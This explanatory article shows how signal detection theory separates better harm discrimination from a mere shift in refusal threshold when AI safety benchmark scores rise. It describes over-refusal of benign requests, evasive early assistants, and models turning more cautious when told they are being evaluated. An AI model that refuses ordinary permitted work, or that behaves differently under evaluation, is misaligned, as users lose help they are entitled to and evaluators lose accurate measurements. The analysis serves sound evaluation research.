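# Reanalysing claimed AI safety improvements for threshold effects

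## How a safety score can rise without better judgement

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. A developer wants its model to refuse to help with a cyberattack but to answer a question about securing a home network. Developers and outside researchers measure how well a model does this with safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. They publish the results in research papers and in system cards, the documents that companies release with a new model. When a score rises from one model to the next, readers naturally take this to mean that the new model recognises harm better.

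The score can also rise because the new model refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, while recognising harm no better than the old one. Truthfulness scores have the same problem, since a model can state fewer falsehoods either because it knows more or because it answers fewer questions.

A safety score can rise because discrimination improves or because the threshold moves. *Discrimination* is how well a model separates two kinds of case, such as harmful and benign requests, regardless of how readily it refuses overall. The *threshold* is the level of apparent risk or doubt at which the model refuses a request or abstains from a question. A *threshold effect* is a change in score caused by moving the threshold while discrimination stays the same. Reanalysing a published gain means using the reported numbers to work out how much of it is a threshold effect.

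### What the usual scores count

Most harmlessness benchmarks consist of harmful requests only. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 models through eight widely used safety benchmarks, five of which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Those five generally award a point for each refusal, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Models that scored higher on two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, also tended to score lower on a benchmark of benign requests that merely look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). This is what one would expect if much of the difference between models were a difference in their threshold for refusing.

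Jailbreak resistance measures the same behaviour under attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to obtain help that the model would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or appending an optimised string of characters. The standard metric is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts judged to have obtained harmful help. A lower rate is better for the defender, and a model that refuses everything should score zero. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate and only 3 evaluated utility, the one metric in the review's tally that might reflect the usefulness lost when a model refuses too much.

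An attack success rate also depends on the *judge*, meaning the rule, model or person that labels each reply. Some judges only search the reply for stock refusal phrases, and others are language models with a rubric. When Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to identical replies from two models under one type of attack, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Changing the cutoff on a single judge's five-point scale moved the rate from 4.6% to 1.3% for the same replies. One judge, OpenAI's moderation classifier, flagged refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. The judge therefore has a threshold too, and a comparison between two models means little unless the judge and its cutoff stay the same.

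The best-known example for truthfulness is a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false. They noted that a model replying "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by this definition, so they also scored informativeness. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A human participant reached 94% and 87%, so a model that always replied "No comment" would have beaten both on truthfulness alone.

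That program and the similar one that prints "I can't help with that" are useful baselines because neither can tell one prompt from another. If either gets a perfect score on a metric, a high score on that metric is not by itself evidence of judgement.

### Four outcomes instead of one

Distinguishing better judgement from a lower threshold for refusal requires testing benign requests as well as harmful ones. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic. For example, a request for a business model for a fake charity is paired with a request for a description of businesses that have misused charitable donations. The pairs help identify models and defences that react to alarming words. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benign requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about refusing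 them, so the labels are still open to some dispute.

The model can refuse or answer either a harmful or a benign request, which gives four possible outcomes. The table gives invented counts for three models and the baseline that always refuses.

| | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Benign, refused | Benign, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 5 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
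| Model C | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Always refuses | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose A is last year's model, and B and C are two candidates to replace it. Each candidate answers 5 harmful requests where A answered 20. A developer could truthfully report a fourfold fall in harmful compliance for either candidate, and a benchmark made up only of harmful requests would give B and C the same score.

B and C each refuse 15 more harmful requests than A, but they differ in the benign columns. C refuses no more benign requests than A, so it must be telling the two kinds apart better, whereas B refuses 15 more. A wrongly answers 20 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5 benign ones, and B has those two counts reversed. A and B score exactly the same on d′ ("d-prime"), the usual measure of discrimination, and B's results are what A would produce with a lower threshold for refusing.

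A model's *hit rate* is the share of harmful requests it refuses, and its *false refusal rate* is the share of benign requests it refuses. Together, the two rates are the model's *operating point*, which is 80% and 5% for model A. A benchmark that contains only harmful requests measures the hit rate but not the false refusal rate.

Language models have no explicit threshold setting, but changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of a user's message, can have an effect similar to the step from A to B. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) put the same test requests to 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 were readier to refuse under prompts that prioritised refusing than under prompts that prioritised answering. Their discrimination, or ability to tell safe requests from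 unsafe ones, changed much less, and the direction of the change varied by model. More detailed instructions made the models more willing to refuse but did not reliably improve their discrimination. The evidence is strongest for the ten open-weight models, each tested on 850 requests per prompt. The three proprietary models were tested on samples of only about 30, so a single refusal could shift a rate by several points.

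Recent announcements show the same patterns as the table, though usually without the counts. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cyber-related coding tests, but also over-refused more. That resembles the step from A to B, though it might include some real improvement, because a model can move its threshold and get better at discriminating at the same time. OpenAI's September 2026 claim for GPT-6 Astra matches the step from A to C. It reported a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, meaning that the model handled unsafe requests more safely and also refused fewer harmless ones.

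In a third announcement, OpenAI reported that refusals on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests rose from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra. These figures give only half an operating point, so the large rise is as compatible with model B as with model C. The Pareto claim makes C more plausible but does not settle the matter, because it rests on a different set of requests.

### The evasive assistants of 2022

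The worry goes back to the first assistants that companies trained to be harmless. Two 2022 papers from Anthropic describe it in the company's own models. Those models are long out of date, so the papers are included here as history, not as evidence about current systems.

In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues described training a model on crowdworkers' preferences in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The workers compared pairs of replies, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the assistant was then trained to write replies that the second model scored highly. Early versions gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

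The diagnosis was that training had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" to prompts that workers wrote to provoke harm was probably enough to score very well, and it was easier to learn than being useful. Anthropic's collection method made this worse because workers in the harmlessness task picked the *more harmful* of two replies, so the data had many examples of what to avoid but very little about what a good answer to a bad request would look like. Raising the share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the problem.

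Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, December 2022) set out to train an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request instead of dodging it. They noted that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. They also traced some of the evasiveness of earlier assistants to the raters. Anthropic had told raters only to choose the more harmless reply, and they often chose an evasive one. For the new comparisons, it told them to prefer the less evasive of two similarly harmless replies.

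The gap in harmlessness ratings between the model trained only to be helpful and the model trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller under the new instruction than in the April paper. The researchers believed the instruction was the reason, but they had also changed the company that supplied the workers, so the comparison does not isolate the instruction's effect. It also does not measure false refusals, because curtly refusing a harmful request is a different fault from refusing a benign one. It does show that part of a published harmlessness gap could depend on whether raters gave credit for evasion.

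### A different "threshold effect"

"Threshold effect" has another meaning in machine learning, which concerns the scoring rule rather than the model's readiness to refuse. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics. For example, if a five-digit sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, and the chance of getting each digit right climbs steadily from 50% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from about 3% to 59%. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only when the correct option ranked first.

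That argument explains only some of the reported jumps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, other researchers have since observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics too. Even where the argument applies, its remedy is a smoother metric, which would not help distinguish model B from model C.

### When a gain survives reanalysis

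A gain *survives reanalysis* if it remains when the two systems are compared at the same false refusal rate or, for factual questions, at the same answer rate (the share of questions a model attempts). Model C's gain survives, and no calculation is needed because A and C both refuse 5 benign requests in 100. B's gain is harder to check because nobody has run A at B's false refusal rate of 20%. An analyst can make A more cautious and test it again, or estimate from A's known operating point how it would perform at that rate. The standard estimate is that A would refuse 95 harmful requests, as many as B, so by that estimate none of B's gain survives.

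Many real cases will fall in between. A fourth model might refuse 95 harmful and 10 benign requests. By the same estimate, A would refuse about 89 harmful requests if its false refusals rose to 10, so roughly 6 points of the 15-point gain would remain.

On factual questions, a threshold can also move the other way, toward answering more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error, which suggests that mostly the threshold changed. The same result would look like a decline in truthfulness if only falsehoods were counted, or like progress if only correct answers were.

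Lowering the threshold can still be a good decision even if the resulting gain fails the test. It does stop some harmful answers, and whether that is worth the extra refusals depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it openly said it had made this trade. It placed guard classifiers, separate models that detect likely misuse, in front of the main model and tuned them "conservatively", knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both correct and false catches. A mistaken catch also did less harm than usual, because flagged requests went to a less capable model instead of being refused.

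Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. The safeguards depend partly on how well their classifiers tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but how strictly to set them is a choice of threshold. For Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but it also began allowing requests to search source code for vulnerabilities. We could count the drop in false positives as better discrimination only if we knew that the classifiers still caught as many of the requests they were meant to block.

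## Calculations that separate discrimination from threshold

The formulas for this kind of reanalysis come from signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s in statistics and the study of perception. In a typical experiment, a listener hears a faint tone on some trials and nothing on others, and says after each trial whether there was a tone. The same formulas work for refusals, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists other uses ranging from lie detection to jury decisions.

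Applied to a language model, the theory supposes that every request produces some apparent risk, which nobody observes directly, and that the model refuses when this risk exceeds its threshold. Harmful requests produce more apparent risk on average, but some harmless requests look worse than some harmful ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth, who used the theory to compare system prompts, caution that it measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. That is not quite the same as recognising harm, since a model might recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway.

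### From counts to a verdict

The analyst needs four counts for each system, from the same prompts and judge. These counts give a hit rate, H, and a false refusal rate, FA (for "false alarm", the psychologists' term). The analyst then converts each rate into a z-score, the point with that proportion of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. Half the area lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0, and 80% lies below 0.842, so z(0.80) = 0.842. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV.

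Two formulas then give discrimination and threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The first, d′, is the distance between the average apparent risk of harmful requests and that of benign ones, in standard deviations. A value of 0 means the model's refusals do not distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. The second, c (for "criterion"), is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the model leans towards answering, and a negative c means it leans towards refusing. The three invented models from the previous section have the following values.

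| | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 5% | 0.842 | −1.645 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 95% | 20% | 1.645 | −0.842 | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Model C | 95% | 5% | 1.645 | −1.645 | 3.29 | 0.00 |

From A to B, c falls by 0.80 and d′ does not change. From A to C, d′ rises by 0.80. The value of c also changes, even though A and C both refuse 5% of benign requests, because the midpoint moves when the two averages move apart. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* avoids this by measuring the threshold from the average of the "no signal" cases, here the benign requests. Measured this way, the threshold is 1.645 for A and C and 0.842 for B. Subtracting d′/2 from Landy's threshold gives the c used here. Some published formulas for c omit the minus sign, so anyone who takes c from a published table should first check its sign convention.

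Rearranging the formula for d′ gives the estimate needed for a verdict, A's hit rate at B's false refusal rate:

H = Φ[d′ + z(FA)]

where Φ ("phi") reverses z and turns a z-score back into a proportion. For A at a false refusal rate of 20%, the sum is 2.487 − 0.842 = 1.645, and Φ(1.645) is 95%. That matches B's hit rate, so none of B's gain survives. The 89% quoted earlier for a false refusal rate of 10% comes from the same formula.

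Psychologists have revised published conclusions in this way. The online game Bad News trains players to spot misinformation, and earlier evaluations suggested it worked. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a meta-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham that reanalysed all the available data. In all but two cases, the game had shifted players' response bias without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

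### Zeros, small counts and uncertainty

The formulas fail at rates of 0% and 100%, whose z-scores are infinite. The *loglinear correction* avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts, separately for harmful and benign requests. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, its advocates recommend applying it whether or not any rate is extreme, which also treats every system in a comparison alike. For model A, 80 refusals out of 100 become 80.5 out of 101, and d′ falls from 2.49 to 2.43. Model B's d′ also falls to 2.43, and model C's falls to 3.21. The program that refuses everything gets a d′ of exactly 0 and a c of about −2.58.

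The correction has a larger effect when a count is zero. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and none of 100 benign ones, its corrected d′ is 4.18. If it refuses none of 1,000 benign ones, its corrected d′ is 4.89. A d′ based on a zero count therefore depends heavily on the size of the test, and such values are not comparable between tests of different sizes.

Very small counts are nearly as troublesome. Suppose a developer reports that a model refused one of 200 benign prompts, a false refusal rate of 0.5%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.013% to 2.75%. At the lower rate, a test of this size would produce at least one refusal only 2.5% of the time, and at the higher rate it would produce one or none equally rarely. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 0.09% to 2.8%. With a hit rate of 80%, the exact interval allows d′ to lie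 anywhere from 2.76 to 4.50, a range more than twice as wide as the gap between A and C. Even a test with no refusals in 200 prompts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.8%.

For less extreme rates, a standard approximation gives the variance of d′:

Var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H)/[N₁·φ(z(H))²] + FA(1 − FA)/[N₂·φ(z(FA))²]

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and φ is the height of the normal curve at the given point. The curve is low in its tails, so dividing by its height makes the variance large for rates near 0% or 100%. With 100 prompts of each kind, C's advantage over A is 0.80 with a 95% margin of ±0.77, so it only just differs from zero. The difference between A and B is 0 with a margin of ±0.71. B could therefore be better than A by nearly as much as C appears to be, so equal values of d′ on a small benchmark are weak evidence of a pure threshold effect. With 1,000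 prompts of each kind, the margins shrink to ±0.24 and ±0.22. These margins treat the runs as independent, but the models answer the same prompts, so an analyst with item-level data could usually narrow them further.

### Other measures and when they mislead

Many papers that report both error rates combine them into a measure simpler than d′. The next table compares several of these measures. Its first four rows show the same discrimination at four thresholds, from lenient to strict, and B is the strictest.

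| | H | FA | H − FA | H ÷ FA | ROC area | H at 5% FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, more lenient | 56% | 1% | 0.55 | 56 | 0.96 | 80% |
| A, as measured | 80% | 5% | 0.75 | 16 | 0.96 | 80% |
| A, threshold at midpoint | 89% | 11% | 0.79 | 8.4 | 0.96 | 80% |
| Model B | 95% | 20% | 0.75 | 4.8 | 0.96 | 80% |
| Model C | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 19 | 0.99 | 95% |

*Youden's J* is H − FA. It usefully gives zero to a program that refuses everything, but it still changes with the threshold. A developer who moved A from the most lenient setting to the midpoint would raise J from 0.55 to 0.79 without changing discrimination. A and B get the same J only because A's miss rate equals B's false-alarm rate, and vice versa.

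The percentage of correct decisions has the same fault. Wixted's encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) compares two people taking a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other has rates of 98% and 50%. They score 84% and 74% correct, yet both have a d′ of about 2.0, so the lower score is not evidence of a worse memory.

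*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked models to predict their own refusals before answering the same requests in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B was better than GPT-5.2 at distinguishing the requests it would refuse from those it would answer, with a d′ of 3.29 against 2.40. But only 80.0% of its predictions were correct, against 88.9% for GPT-5.2, because it predicted refusal far too often (c = −0.86).

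Research on eyewitnesses relied for decades on the ratio H ÷ FA, here the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, argue that the ratio mixes a witness's ability to tell guilty from innocent suspects with the witness's willingness to pick someone. In the table, the ratio falls from 56 to under 5 as A's threshold drops, and it makes the most lenient setting look about three times as good as model C, which is actually better.

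The *area under the ROC curve* summarises every operating point a system can reach. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request appears riskier to the system than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect discrimination. An analyst with only one operating point can estimate the area as Φ(d′/√2), but this gives no information beyond d′. The area is more useful with many operating points, because estimating it then requires no assumption about the shapes of the two distributions. With few points, the estimate can still be inaccurate because analysts often join them with straight lines. This leaves out part of the area under a curved ROC, and the amount lost depends on where the points lie.

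The full area under the curve also includes parts no developer would use, such as where a model refuses half of all benign requests. If two curves cross, the system with the larger area may perform worse at a false refusal rate of 2%. Eyewitness researchers use a partial area because a lineup limits the false identification rate. A partial area would also suit refusals, though for a different reason.

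The hit rate at a fixed false refusal rate shows most directly whether a claimed improvement survives correction for threshold effects, and readers need no statistics to understand it. But the size of the improvement depends on the false refusal rate chosen. At 5%, C refuses 15 percentage points more of the harmful requests than A. At 1%, the formula gives hit rates of 56% for A and 83% for C, a gap of 27 points. Unless someone has run both systems at the chosen rate, the comparison depends on the same assumptions as d′.

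### What one operating point cannot settle

The main assumption behind d′ is that apparent risk varies as much among harmful requests as among benign ones. Harmful requests might well vary more, since some are blatant and others are well disguised. If so, moving the threshold changes d′ even though discrimination stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no decisions alone are not enough to check this assumption. Checking it requires graded responses, such as confidence ratings, which give several operating points from one test.

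With several operating points from one model, an analyst can plot z(H) against z(FA). If both distributions are normal, the points fall on a straight line whose slope, s, is the standard deviation for benign requests divided by that for harmful ones. Equal variances give a slope of 1. One operating point each from A and B is not enough to tell which model discriminates better, because the answer depends on A's slope. With a slope of 1, A would refuse 95% of harmful requests at a false refusal rate of 20%, the same as B. With a slope of 0.6, A would refuse about 91%, and about 4 points of B's 15-point gain would remain. With a slope of 1.25, A would refuse about 97%, slightly more than B.

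A measure called d_a allows for the difference in variance:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] · [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

When s is 1, d_a equals d′. When s is 0.6, A has a d_a of 2.22 and B has 2.61. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, tested d_a in simulated memory experiments. They compared pairs of conditions with identical discrimination but different thresholds, and counted how often each measure showed a difference that did not exist. They ran 10,000 experiments for each of 1,962 combinations of settings. H − FA, d′ and the area from joined-up points showed false differences too often under many settings. With normal distributions, d_a showed them at the expected rate of 5%, whether or not the variances were equal.

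Collecting more data does not solve the problem. In earlier simulations, which Levi and colleagues set out to replicate, the rate of false findings rose toward 100% as experiments grew larger. A large benchmark might therefore show a spurious improvement in d′ that recurs in every replication.

The ROC curve might also have a different shape. If a model recognised some harmful requests and some benign ones with certainty and guessed on the rest, its ROC curve would be a straight line, and J would be the right measure. A's predicted hit rate at a false refusal rate of 10% would then be 85% instead of 89%, so a rival that refused 95% of harmful requests at that rate would keep 10 points of its gain over A instead of 6.

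This problem has arisen in research on reasoning. People are more likely to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and many studies concluded that believability affects how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Those studies used an index that assumes a straight-line ROC. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes how Dube and colleagues collected confidence ratings and found that the results for believable and unbelievable arguments lay on one curve, so believability had changed the threshold rather than discrimination.

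The choice of prompts affects d′ too. Suppose someone replaced A's 100 harmful-looking benign prompts with requests for bread recipes, and A's false refusal rate fell from 5% to 0.5%. A's d′ would rise to 3.42, higher than C's, although the model was the same. Gondil found that d′ fell by 40–75% near the boundary, on requests where a model's behaviour varied between paraphrases. When Gupta and Tanwisuth recalculated d′ on different subsets of prompts, its absolute values changed, though the effects on c kept their direction. A d′ from one benchmark therefore cannot serve as a baseline for a d′ from another.

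### Temperature as a supposed threshold control

If an analyst could move a model's threshold with a single setting, they could trace its ROC curve without most of these assumptions. Temperature looks like a candidate because it controls how randomly each next word is chosen without altering the scores the model has computed for the possible words. Similarly, in experiments on people, changing the rewards for right and wrong answers makes participants more willing to say yes without changing what they see or hear.

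Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used factual questions to test whether temperature only moves the threshold. The hypotheses and analyses were preregistered. Three small open models each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 answers in all. Correct answers corresponded to harmful requests and wrong answers to benign ones. The evidence was the average log-probability the model gave the words of its answer. If temperature only moved the threshold, the ROC area should have stayed constant to within 0.016.

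Instead, the area rose by between 0.07 and 0.15 from the lowest temperature to the highest, and the threshold moved as well. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and on one of the two question sets the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Higher temperatures spread out the probability scores, which separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, but they also changed the answers being scored.

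The slopes were below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. On trivia questions they were roughly 0.5 to 0.65 for the two instruction-tuned models and just under 0.8 for the base model. Equal-variance d′ would have been the wrong measure for every one of them. (Anyone reusing Cacioli's methods should take the formula for d_a from Levi and colleagues, because Cacioli's version fits the inverse of the ratio that the text defines.)

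It is unclear how much of this applies to refusals. The experiment measured confidence in factual answers, using compressed models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A human check found that the automatic scorer marked about 30% of correct answers wrong, and one model's d_a depended heavily on how Cacioli grouped the scores. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the slope is 1 or that temperature changes only the threshold.

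System prompts are an imperfect way to vary the threshold. In the same study, a cautious prompt barely moved the threshold and reduced d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. Gupta and Tanwisuth shifted the threshold more in their work on refusals, where average c fell from 0.55 under prompts that prioritised answering to 0.30 under prompts that prioritised refusing. For comparison, c falls by 0.80 from A to B. However, they drew their ROC curves from the equal-variance formula, so the curves do not test that formula. The cleanest method is to record a score for every request and vary the cutoff afterwards, which leaves the requests and the scores unchanged. Guard classifiers routinely produce such a score.

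### When moving the threshold is the right decision

B can make people safer than A regardless of d′, as a developer might reasonably object. We can use signal detection theory to calculate when the lower threshold is worth its extra refusals.

Let p be the share of requests that are harmful. A model should refuse when the expected cost of answering exceeds the expected cost of refusing, in other words when

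P(harmful | evidence) × cost of harmful compliance > P(benign | evidence) × cost of false refusal

Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the request is harmful than if it is benign. The model should refuse when the ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of false refusal / cost of harmful compliance)

With normal distributions of equal variance, the log likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is x·d′. Setting this equal to ln β gives the best threshold, c = ln β/d′.

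Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful and that a harmful answer is as bad as 100 false refusals. Then β = 99 × 1/100 = 0.99, and with A's d′ of 2.49 the best c is almost exactly 0. If a harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, β is 0.099 and the best c is about −0.93, which is even stricter than B's setting. At that threshold, A would refuse 98.5% of harmful requests and 38% of benign ones. The next table gives the total loss from 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, in units of one false refusal and rounded to the nearest ten.

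| | Harmful answer costs 100 | Harmful answer costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2,500 | 20,500 |
| Model B | 2,480 | 6,980 |
| A at its best threshold | 2,130 | 5,220 |
| Model C | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| C at its best threshold | 1,000 | 2,660 |

When harmful answers are given the lower weight, A and B have nearly the same total loss. At the higher weight, B's loss is about a third of A's, so replacing A with B is a real gain in safety even though discrimination has not improved. In 10,000 requests, B prevents 15 harmful answers but adds 1,485 false refusals, so A and B break even when one harmful answer counts as much as 99 false refusals. At the higher weight, A at its best threshold does slightly better than C at its tested threshold, but once C's threshold is adjusted too, its loss is about half of A's lowest.

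The best threshold depends just as strongly on how common harmful requests are. If only 1 in 1,000 were harmful, the best c would return to about 0 even with the heavier weight on misses. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners. Missing a bomb would be catastrophic, which favours a low threshold, but bombs are extremely rare, which favours a high one. Benchmarks often contain about as many harmful prompts as benign ones, so the threshold that gives the best benchmark score may be a poor one for ordinary use.

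Making false refusals less harmful, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, also favours a lower threshold. The formula simplifies by treating all harmful requests as equally serious and ignoring users who rephrase a request until it works. A developer and its critics may also disagree about how serious each kind of error is. Rotello and Chen make the corresponding point about eyewitnesses: base rates and the seriousness of errors help to decide where the threshold should be, but have no bearing on how to measure discrimination.

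## Harmlessness gains checked against refusals of benign requests

To check a harmlessness gain, an analyst needs benign requests that a model might refuse. Requests for bread recipes are unsuitable because nearly every model answers them, whatever its refusal threshold.

Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, the first benchmark designed to measure refusals of benign requests, and published it in 2024. It has 250 safe prompts in ten categories, which they wrote by hand to look like unsafe requests. A typical example is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a computer program. Another 200 prompts are unsafe, so a single test measures both how often a model refuses unsafe requests and how often it refuses safe ones.

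Cui and colleagues extended the idea with OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts. They tested 32 models from eight families and found that safer models also tended to refuse more benign prompts, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues recount in *RefusalBench* (2026). Those models are now out of date, but the result was early evidence that a safety ranking could partly measure how strict models are.

### Strictness across 134 models

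Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In their version, the probability that a model earns the point on a given item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. If a is 2, a model with ability one unit above the item's difficulty earns the point 88% of the time, and a model one unit below earns it 12% of the time. Psychometricians use the term "discrimination" for a, but it is a property of the item, not a measure of how well a model separates harmful requests from benign ones.

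On a benchmark of harmful requests, models generally score a point by refusing, so "ability" there mostly means readiness to refuse. In one of the study's experiments, the researchers used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This increased the models' estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of refusing an item with a = 1 from 50% to 84%. A statistical check for unnatural answer patterns flagged only 35% of these runs, because a model that is more cautious about everything looks much like an ordinary model with higher ability. The experiment included no benign requests, so we cannot tell whether the models also changed in how well they distinguish harmful requests from benign ones.

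The comparison between benchmarks uses the 134 models with a valid score on every item. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two benchmarks reward largely the same behaviour. The negative correlations given earlier (−0.67 to −0.77) are based on benign requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset of OR-Bench in which models score points for answering. The researchers place all three benchmarks on a single dimension, which they call refusal strictness, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end from the other two.

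Strictness explains only part of the variation in ability. A single dimension accounts for 47% of it, while three account for 77%. Two other benchmarks of harmful or risky requests, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, form a separate group without the same trade-off against benign requests, so some refusals of harmful requests might depend on more than a general readiness to refuse. But these are also the only two benchmarks in the study whose judges search replies for set phrases, and this shared scoring method may partly explain why they group together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly tell from their data whether there are two dimensions or three.

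Even a strong correlation across models does not show that any particular release was a threshold move. Suppose one developer's model goes from refusing 90% of harmful and 20% of benign requests to 95% and 15%, and another developer's goes from 50% and 5% to 55% and 3%. Across these four models, the refusal rates for harmful and benign requests are positively correlated, yet each release refused more harmful requests and fewer benign ones than its predecessor. The correlation comes entirely from the difference between the developers.

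The real correlations also allow exceptions. Squaring −0.77 gives 0.59, so about 41% of the variation in one score has no linear relationship with the other. The correlation is a good reason to ask for the false refusal rate whenever a developer announces a higher HarmBench score, but it is not a substitute for that rate.

### What clearer system prompts change

An experiment bears more directly on the question if it changes one thing about a model and keeps the test requests fixed. XSTest had already shown that safety-oriented system prompts can increase both correct and false refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured the effect more systematically by writing each of their eight kinds of system prompt at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might contain only "prioritize safety". An explicit one gave conditions for declining, and the clearest added a default for doubtful cases, such as refusing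 when unsure.

| Prompt | Average d′ | Average c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| Explicit, with a default | 2.41 | 0.363 |

The fall in c was statistically significant at each step, and 12 of the 13 models had a lower c under the clearest prompts than under the vague ones. The differences in d′ were not significant.

Converted back into rates, the averages correspond to a model that refuses 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones under a vague prompt, and 80% and 5.8% under the clearest prompt. If only the threshold had moved, a model refusing 5.8% of safe requests would have refused 78.6% of unsafe ones. So about 3.6 points of the 5-point gain in unsafe requests refused are a threshold effect, and the other 1.4 depend on a rise in d′ that could be due to chance.

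Discrimination depended far more on the model than on the prompt. Differences between models accounted for 91% of the variation in d′ that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for the kind of prompt and about 1% for its clarity. A gain from rewriting the system prompt therefore deserves more suspicion than a gain from a new model, which may reflect better discrimination.

These results have several weaknesses. The samples for the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were small. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model and saw only the replies, not the requests. On 105 replies from the proprietary models, its final labels matched those of a single human rater 69% of the time (κ = 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

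Gupta and Tanwisuth also assumed equal variances, but this matters little for the clarity result because the threshold moved only slightly. Even if the true slope were 0.6, a shift of that size would lower d′ by only about 0.07, too little to hide a large improvement.

### Refusals of biology research requests

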